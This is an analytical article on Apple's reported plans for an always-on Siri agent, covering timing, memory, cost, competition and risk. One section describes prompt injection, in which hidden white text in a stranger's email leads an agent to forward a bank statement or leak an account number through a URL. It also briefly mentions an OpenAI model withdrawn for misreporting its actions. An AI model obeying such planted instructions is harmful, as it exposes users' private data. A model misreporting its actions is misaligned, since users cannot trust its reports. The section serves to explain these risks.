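Gurman also connected the plans for Siri with a change in how Apple is developing iOS 28, its next major iPhone software. Ternus has adjusted the schedule to give engineers more time to explore features, according to a November 9 MacDailyNews headline. *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026) covers the meeting, and a separate headline on the same site also mentions more time for iOS 28 engineers to build new features.

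Giving engineers more time can speed up development, because a team that has to settle its list of features early tends to choose ones it already knows how to build. Nobody at Apple can know in advance how often an always-on Siri should interrupt its user, for example. Engineers have to build a version, use it for a few weeks and change it. If the schedule leaves no time for that, the feature has to wait for the following year's release.

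Apple showed both Apple Intelligence and Siri AI at its developer conference in June, and it released iOS 27 in September. If it keeps to those months in 2027, longer exploration leaves less time for testing. Apple could avoid that by holding some features back for later updates, as it did with the app controls in iOS 27.3. An agent that is "part of iOS 28" might therefore not be in the first version.

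This makes "as early as next year" a very loose forecast. Any of the following would satisfy it:

- Apple demonstrates an always-on Siri in June 2027, with no release date.
- Developers get a beta that summer, perhaps after a waitlist.
- Users get it in the fall, in English only and with a beta label.
- Siri starts doing one narrow job by itself, such as following deliveries.

Siri AI went through the middle two stages in 2026, two years after Apple first demonstrated many of its features. Gurman's forecast does not include the date that matters to users, when they can give Siri a standing goal and close the app.

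### The memory graph

Apple is also developing a "Memory Graph" for Siri AI's personal context, according to a headline on iClarified from early November. A graph in computing stores items and the connections between them, so the name suggests that Siri would keep these connections instead of working them out again for each request.

Siri AI can already search an index of the user's mail, messages and photos. Suppose a washing machine is due to arrive on Friday and the user asks whether that will be a problem. Siri has to find the shop's email, check Friday in the calendar and notice that the user will be working in another city. A memory graph might link the user to a regular Friday trip, and the washing machine to its order, shop and delivery date, before the user asks. Siri could then answer faster and would be less likely to miss the trip. This is a guess based on the graph's name and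 stated purpose.

The graph would supply some of the memory an always-on agent needs, but perhaps not all of it. The agent needs information about the user, such as the Friday trips, and a record of its own work, such as which delays it has already reported. Personal context covers the first, and Apple could build an excellent version of it without building the second.

Stored connections can also go out of date. If the user changes jobs and stops traveling on Fridays, Siri might reject a convenient delivery slot because of a trip the user no longer takes. An assistant that searched the calendar each time would not make that mistake. The user would need a way to see and correct what the graph contains, especially once Siri acts on it without being asked.

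### The job listings

On November 20, *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent* (Pandey, 2026) reported on new Apple job listings for work on a personal AI agent. Pandey describes the agent as a rival to Muse and Dots that could complete complex tasks for the user.

Apple's job listings are evidence that doesn't depend on Gurman's sources. A company rarely advertises for engineers to work on something it has no interest in, so the listings support his claim that Apple wants to build an agent, but they do little to support his date. A person who applies in November might start in January or February, four or five months before the June conference. Apple may already have a team for new hires to join, or it may only be starting to assemble one.

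The phrase "complex tasks" also doesn't specify what kind of agent Apple has in mind. Booking a ski weekend is complex but doesn't require a standing goal. Following a refund for three weeks does, even though each step is simple. The people Apple hires might improve the planning loop, which would help Siri book the weekend but not follow the refund.

### Which missing parts this would supply

The table lists the seven parts an always-on agent needs, what Siri AI has of each, and the related work that Apple has announced or others have reported.

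| Part | Siri AI in late 2026 | Work that could supply or improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored goal | None known | Part of the aim Gurman reports |
| Memory | An index of the user's data, and saved conversations | The memory graph, for facts about the user |
| Trigger | None; the user starts every task | Implied by Gurman's report |
| Planning loop | Plans the steps of one request | Possibly the work in the job listings |
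| Tools | Actions that apps declare | The iOS 27.3 app controls, which Apple has announced |
| A machine that stays awake | None; Apple's servers keep nothing afterward | Implied by Gurman's report |
| Approval rule | Unclear for other companies' apps | Implied by Ternus's condition about risk |

The most concrete work is on the memory graph, better planning and more app actions, which build on parts Siri AI already has in some form. These would improve Siri AI even if Apple never built an always-on agent. Siri AI completely lacks the goal, the trigger and the machine, and only an aim has been reported for those.

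The three missing parts also have to work together. A stored instruction to watch a price needs a trigger, and the trigger is of little use if the only machine is asleep when it goes off. Apple could probably add a simple goal and trigger fairly quickly, because Shortcuts can already start an automation at a set time and Notify Me can already watch a web page. Connecting these to Siri's planning would let Siri decide what a change means for the user, which neither feature can do now. This would be a modest way to "begin" in 2027, though no report describes Apple doing it.

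### The people who would build it

Mike Rockwell, who has run Siri since March 2025, may not stay to build it. Levytam describes him as weighing his future, and TecStudio's *Ternus cobra de Federighi aceleração no software após reunião a portas fechadas* (2026) also reports that he could still leave. This is weaker evidence than the account of the meeting because Rockwell had not yet made a decision.

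Rockwell took over the month Apple postponed the new Siri, and Apple released Siri AI 18 months later. If he left, a successor who arrived in early 2027 would have much less time before iOS 28. They might also want to change the design, which could eventually improve the product but would make a 2027 release less likely.

Amar Subramanya, who is in charge of Apple's models, could give Siri a model that plans better and makes fewer mistakes on long tasks. But someone on the product side has to decide where a goal is stored, what starts the work and when Siri should ask for consent. Siri AI has more gaps on the product side than in its models, so losing Rockwell could delay an agent even if Subramanya's models improved quickly.

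Federighi oversees both parts of the work, so his reported doubts could influence the result more than either man's plans. They might delay the agent or lead Apple to give it narrower permissions at first. Ternus can set the pace from above, but Federighi's teams will make most of the detailed choices.

### Where it would run

Apple has not said where an always-on Siri would run, a choice that would affect almost everything else about the assistant. MacDailyNews' account of Gurman's report doesn't include that detail either.

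Running the agent on the iPhone would fit Apple's current design best. The phone could store the goal, wake when an email arrived, and send a Private Cloud Compute server only what was needed for the next step. The server would reply and keep none of the data, as it does now. This would be enough for the washing machine on Tuesday evening, because the user's phone is on silent at the cinema but still receives the shop's email.

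A longer job, such as spending two hours comparing internet providers, would use a lot of battery and would stop if the phone lost its connection. A Mac at home could take over for people who own one and leave it on, but most iPhone owners could not rely on that.

Apple could instead give each user a cloud computer, as its three competitors do. The agent could then work all night with the phone switched off. But Apple would have to store the user's goals, and probably some of their mail, on a machine that keeps running. This would break its current promise to store nothing, so Apple would need a new promise and a new way for outsiders to check it. Meta faces a similar problem with its planned Confidential VM.

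Judging from its existing system, Apple seems most likely to run short checks on the phone and longer jobs on a server, though it may have found a better approach.

### Whose model, and which websites

The choice of model is also open. The obvious candidate is a successor to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which already handles Siri AI's hardest requests. Apple could also use another supplier for some jobs if its agreement with Google is, as reported, not exclusive. An always-on agent would make many more small decisions than Siri does, such as whether an email is relevant to a goal. Apple could leave most of these to its own small models on the phone and save the more expensive model for planning.

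Whether Siri could operate websites matters more to users. With app actions alone, a standing goal would work with only some shops, whereas a browser would let Siri try any shop that did not block it.

MacDailyNews gives examples of jobs for an agentic Siri, such as tracking a refund. It introduces them with "could mean", so the examples may be its own. Siri could do all of these jobs without a browser if the information arrives by email or is in the user's files, and none requires it to send, buy or change anything.

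An agent limited to such jobs would be much easier for Apple to release. If it misread an email about a refund, the user would get a wrong report, which is annoying but less harmful than a wrong purchase. Dots already have this limit when they work without a request. The user would still have to fill in the refund form, so Siri would match its competitors only in monitoring, not in completing tasks.

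### What it would cost

Apple has not set a price for an agent, but its chief financial officer, Kevan Parekh, explained on the November call how the company accounts for Siri AI. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) quotes him as saying that Apple will record the cloud costs as a cost of its services business. Apple also treats part of each device's price as payment for included services, such as Maps, iCloud and Siri, and counts that part as revenue gradually over the life of the device. Siri AI is one of those services from the December quarter.

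The customer pays once for the phone, and Apple pays for servers as long as the customer uses it. This works well for an assistant that costs nothing while nobody is asking it anything, but an always-on agent keeps costing money. As a hypothetical example, an agent that used $2 of computing per user each month would cost Apple $96 per phone over four years, and $2.4 billion a year for 100 million users. Apple would have to raise the price of the phone, accept a lower profit or charge for heavy use.

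Apple has less room to accept a lower profit than it did earlier in 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, had reached 50%, but the company forecast 45% to 46% for the December quarter, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. Ternus expected memory prices to keep rising. Expensive memory also makes it harder for Apple to avoid server costs by running a larger model on the phone, since the better of its two on-device models already needs a device with plenty of memory.

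Charging for heavy use would be the smallest change. Apple already gives iCloud+ subscribers a larger daily allowance of the AI features that run on its servers. Snell sees iCloud+ turning from a storage plan into a broader membership, which now includes Apple TV and Apple Arcade in 100 countries. Apple could give everyone a few standing goals and offer subscribers more goals or more frequent checks, much as OpenAI limits scheduled tasks for ChatGPT's free users.

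## Whether Apple is right to wait

Cost is one reason to hold back an always-on Siri. John Ternus gave another on Apple's earnings call of November 2, 2026, when analysts asked about the shift toward consumer agents such as Muse. *Apple's new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Ternus called Siri "primarily request-based today" and agentic abilities "promising tools for users". He emphasized security and privacy and warned that people have to know exactly what they are letting an agent access.

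AppleInsider reported that Apple must first be sure users understand the risks, but this is a paraphrase that goes further than the words Herrera quotes. Meta and OpenAI could also tell people to know what they are agreeing to, and both have released agents, so only the stronger condition in the paraphrase is a reason to wait.

Ternus also told Wired that Apple did not want to release AI for its own sake, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language summary, *Гендиректор Apple пояснив, чому компанія не поспішає впроваджувати штучний інтелект* (2026). He said that when Apple gets a feature right, people don't have to think about whether AI is behind it. That is a good rule for a feature that sorts photos, but it is harder to apply to an agent because he also wants users to know what they have let it access.

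### How a stranger's email becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is the main danger behind such warnings. A language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and whatever the agent has just read as one stretch of text, whereas a database program can keep commands and data strictly apart. The model has to infer from context whether a sentence in an email is information or an order, and an attacker can keep rewording the sentence until the model follows it.

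Suppose a user has told an agent to watch deliveries, and a stranger sends an email titled "Your delivery has changed". The visible text is an ordinary notice. Below it, in white letters on a white background, is an instruction that any assistant rebooking the delivery must first forward the latest bank statement to the courier. The agent opens the email because it is watching deliveries, treats the instruction as part of its task and forwards the statement. The user has made no mistake and may never see the white text.

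The attack needs the three things Willison listed in 2025: private data, tools that can act, and text from strangers. If the agent lacks any one of them, the attack can't leak the bank statement. But a useful agent tends to need all three, and limiting its tools is hard because even opening a web page sends data. If the hidden note tells the agent to open a web address ending in the user's account number, the site's owner receives the number when the agent opens the page. An agent that can only read may therefore still leak data, unless its software restricts which addresses it can open.

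Siri AI already combines all three, since it can search the user's mail and send messages, so Apple has accepted some of this risk. But Siri doesn't read anything until the user makes a request, and the user is usually there when it acts. An always-on agent would read an attacker's email when it arrived, so the attacker could send it while the user was asleep.

It is harder to say how often such attacks would succeed. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* noted in June that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real-world use. Reviewers have since tried Siri AI, Muse and Dots, but mainly to see how useful they were. Meta and OpenAI acknowledge that their defenses are incomplete, but this doesn't show how often attacks would get through.

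Even a low success rate would matter, because an attacker can send the same email to everyone. An email that fooled an agent once in a thousand tries would pose little risk to any one user, but sending it to ten million users would still compromise about 10,000 of them. An attacker could also send one person a hundred different emails. If each had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why an agent that works well in ordinary use could still be unsafe when attackers search for its weaknesses.

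### Why asking the user is only a partial defense

An approval request lets the user stop a model's mistake before it causes harm. In the delivery example, the phone would show that the agent was about to send a bank statement to an unfamiliar address, and a user who read this would refuse. The check works even if none of the software detected that the hidden text was an attack.

Asking for approval protects users only if they read the request. An agent that asked 20 times a day would ask 7,300 times a year. If one of those requests came from an attacker, the user would probably have approved thousands of harmless ones first. Meta's executives gave approval fatigue as a reason to let Muse do lower-risk jobs without asking each time. The attacker can also influence what the request looks like. "Send the courier the document they asked for?" sounds routine, especially to someone glancing at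 a phone.

An agent can reduce the problem by asking for approval only before steps that would have serious consequences or be hard to undo. The request should also show the actual recipient and attachment, taken directly from the pending email, because a model misled by the attacker may write a misleading summary. Approval doesn't prevent false reports after the action. An agent could still misreport what it did, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra for that fault.

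This weakens the argument for waiting until users understand the risks. Users who understand them may connect fewer accounts or set stricter approval rules, which would limit the damage, but they still can't see instructions written in white text on a white background. Apple can reduce that risk more by changing what the agent can do than by waiting for users to learn about it.

### What Apple could lose

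Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, an investment firm, worries more about the competition. After the earnings call, he wrote on X that Apple clearly did not want to talk about personalized agents, which he called "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem". According to Prior, Munster also estimated that roughly 20 million people worldwide already relied on such agents and that the number could reach a billion within a few years.

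Prior gives no basis for either figure. The first is plausible if it counts accounts, because people in the United States and Canada had set up more than 10 million Muse accounts by late October. Far fewer people used Muse every week, so "relied on" is probably too strong. To reach a billion, the number of users would have to grow fiftyfold, or about 2.7 times a year for four years. That is possible if OpenAI can afford the servers, since it could give a dot to each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users.

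Fortune describes Munster as an Apple investor, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate a threat to the company, unless he hopes to push it into acting. He was more patient in June, when MacDailyNews' *Apple likely still has two-plus years to get Siri AI right* (2026) reported his view the day after Apple announced Siri AI. All three competing agents came out between the two statements, which may explain the change in tone.

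IT之家's *Meta Muse爆火，美银警示AI智能体或冲击苹果服务业务收入* (2026) describes a late-September note to investors by Wamsi Mohan, an analyst at Bank of America. Mohan argued that Apple could keep every phone sale and still lose the business of helping people find products, sending them to shops and starting purchases.

Someone booking a hotel might search in Safari, which can earn Apple a share of Google's advertising revenue, and then pay with Apple Pay, which can earn it a small fee. If they ask Muse instead, it can use its connections to Expedia and PayPal. Apple has sold the phone either way, but it may earn nothing from the booking. Mohan still recommended buying Apple's shares, citing its huge number of customers and its reputation for privacy.

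Apple's results do not yet show whether it is right to wait. Snell reports four straight quarters of iPhone growth of around 20%, helped somewhat by higher prices. Services grew by almost 10%, the slowest rate in three years. Exchange rates seem to have been a major cause of the slower growth, and Muse launched less than three weeks before the quarter ended, so this is weak evidence that what Mohan fears has begun. The iPhone figures show that two years of missing Siri features did not stop people from buying phones, but they are little help in judging the effect of competition from agents, which had barely begun.

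In a passage quoted by Hackett (2026), Mark Gurman argues that agents will soon be good enough to displace many touch-based apps, with exceptions such as video and games. He also says OpenAI will release a device built around Dots in 2027. Hackett doubts that the iPhone will seem outdated to most people in five years. In the Wired interview, Ternus also rejected the idea that agents would soon replace apps. For now, agents still use the phone. Muse spread through the App Store, and a dot cannot buy anything until its user approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID.

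### Yearly releases and an agent's memory

Mohan also pointed out that Apple usually releases one major software update a year, while an agent's maker can improve it every day. Chawake (2026) makes a similar argument in *Apple's AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*. OpenAI, for example, added payments to Dots and cut the price of the cheapest plan that includes them by 80%, both within about nine weeks of launch.

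The comparison is slightly unfair to Apple. Apple added languages to Siri AI in October and released a beta with new app controls in November, and it can change the models on its servers without updating anyone's phone. But shops can't offer customers their own Siri actions until spring 2027. Apple could also be slow to correct a mistake in an always-on agent. If Siri interrupted people too often and the fix had to wait for the next version of iOS, many users might turn Siri off before it arrived.

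The other argument is that people may form habits with rival AI while Apple waits. In *Rival AI Habit Formation Poses Longer-Term Threat To Apple*, Scott (2026) credits Gurman with the idea that millions of people could be deeply embedded in competing platforms within a year. Apple would then find it harder to make money from its own agent.

Someone who switched to a new Siri agent after a year with Muse could easily replace much of what Muse knows about them, because Siri can already search their messages, mail and calendar. They could ask Muse to write down the rest. Moving their standing goals would take more work, because they would have to find all of them, hand over half-finished jobs such as chasing a late refund, and decide again what the agent may do on its own.

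A user who switched after a year would also have to learn which jobs Siri did well and which ones needed checking, as they had with Muse. Switching would therefore be a real inconvenience, though a smaller one than moving to an agent from a new company that had none of their data. The user could also try Siri on one or two jobs before giving up Muse.

### Whether Apple chose to be late

Apple probably isn't "waiting" in the sense of holding back an agent it could release. *Apple Will Charge Rent to Every Agent* (Feeley, 2026) summarizes a November 19 Bloomberg report that Apple's development of an autonomous assistant was still at an early stage. Apple had considered introducing the assistant as soon as the end of 2027, by which time Grok Bot would have been available for more than a year. Gurman's account of Ternus pressing for faster work also makes a deliberate delay unlikely.

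Apple's delay of the new Siri in 2025 also involved both failure and choice. Apple chose not to release unreliable software, but it faced that choice only because the engineering had fallen short. Robby Walker, then in charge of Siri, told staff that the features weren't ready for the public "even though our competitors might have launched them" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*).

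Something similar seems to be true of the agent. Apple spent 2025 and much of 2026 finishing an assistant it had promised in 2024, which left less time to build anything beyond it. Caution may influence what Apple eventually releases, but it probably explains little of the present gap. Ternus may still be right about the risks, even if Apple is late because of its own mistakes.

### iPhone owners do not have to wait

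Apple's caution protects its customers less because Muse, Dots and Grok Bot all work on the iPhone. By the end of September, Muse had led the US App Store's free app chart for two weeks in a row, according to IT之家. Customers who don't want to wait for Apple can already give an agent access to their email, and those who choose Muse would be trusting Meta, whose privacy record is in dispute.

iOS still limits the harm an outside agent can do by keeping it out of private messages and other apps. According to Scientific American, Apple argued that European law would force it to give competing assistants the same deep access to user data as Siri. The law might create a security risk, but keeping competitors out would also give Apple's own agent a commercial advantage.

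More cautious customers who avoid Muse may also look elsewhere instead of waiting for Siri. Tsai, who distrusts both xAI and Meta, wrote in September that Google might eventually have something "more trustworthy and powerful".

Feeley thinks Apple could profit from other companies' agents in the meantime by charging them for access to its devices. He compares this with the App Store, which Apple opened in 2008 with a 30% commission after Steve Jobs had said the company didn't intend to make money from it. Such a fee would make waiting less costly for Apple, but it would be hard to collect from an agent that reads a Gmail inbox and orders from a shop's website on its own cloud computer, because neither task requires iOS.

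### Apple's earlier late entries

Some of Apple's supporters see lateness as part of its method. *Siri's growing pains*, from the Wisconsin School of Business, describes the "Jobs playbook" as "not being first, but being best", and argues that Apple Intelligence can follow it. The iPod and the iPhone, for example, came out after other companies' music players and smartphones.

These are poor comparisons. An agent learns its user's habits and may be partway through a task, such as pursuing a refund, which makes it harder to replace than an old music player. Music players also had to be replaced eventually, and their owners could then choose Apple's. Meta offers Muse as a free download on the iPhone, which the makers of the older phones could not do with their products.

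Apple Maps is a closer match. In 2012 it replaced Google's as the iPhone's standard map app, and the first version was so unreliable that Tim Cook apologized and suggested competitors' maps. Apple improved it over the following years and kept many users, partly because it came with the phone. Google Maps also remained popular on the iPhone. A late Siri agent could do equally well without driving out Muse or Dots, provided the first version did not lose people's trust. An agent's mistakes could do more harm than wrong directions, for example by sending a user's bank statement to a stranger.

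Siri's history is a reason not to put too much weight on timing. Apple brought Siri to the iPhone in 2011, three years before Amazon introduced Alexa, but then lost the lead.

### What Apple could release sooner

The risk of prompt injection is a good reason to hold back an agent that sends messages and buys things while its user is away, but a weaker reason to hold back one that only watches for changes and reports them.

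| | Reads private data | Reads strangers' text | Can send or buy | User is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI now | Yes | When a request leads to it | It can send messages; ordering depends on the app | Usually |
| An agent that only watches and reports | Yes | As it arrives | No | Not necessarily |
| A full always-on agent | Yes | As it arrives | Yes | Not necessarily |

The watching agent would still carry some risk. A fake delivery email could make it send a false alert, perhaps with a link to a fraudulent shop. Apple would also have to stop it from opening web addresses supplied by strangers, because opening them could leak data. But the agent could not forward a bank statement, and it would send fewer approval requests, so users would have less reason to stop reading them.

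Apple has not explained why users would need to understand more before getting this version. On the evening of the washing machine delay, this version would read the shop's email, check the calendar and send one message to the user at the cinema. After the film, the user could ask Siri to book the Saturday slot, if the shop's app allowed it.
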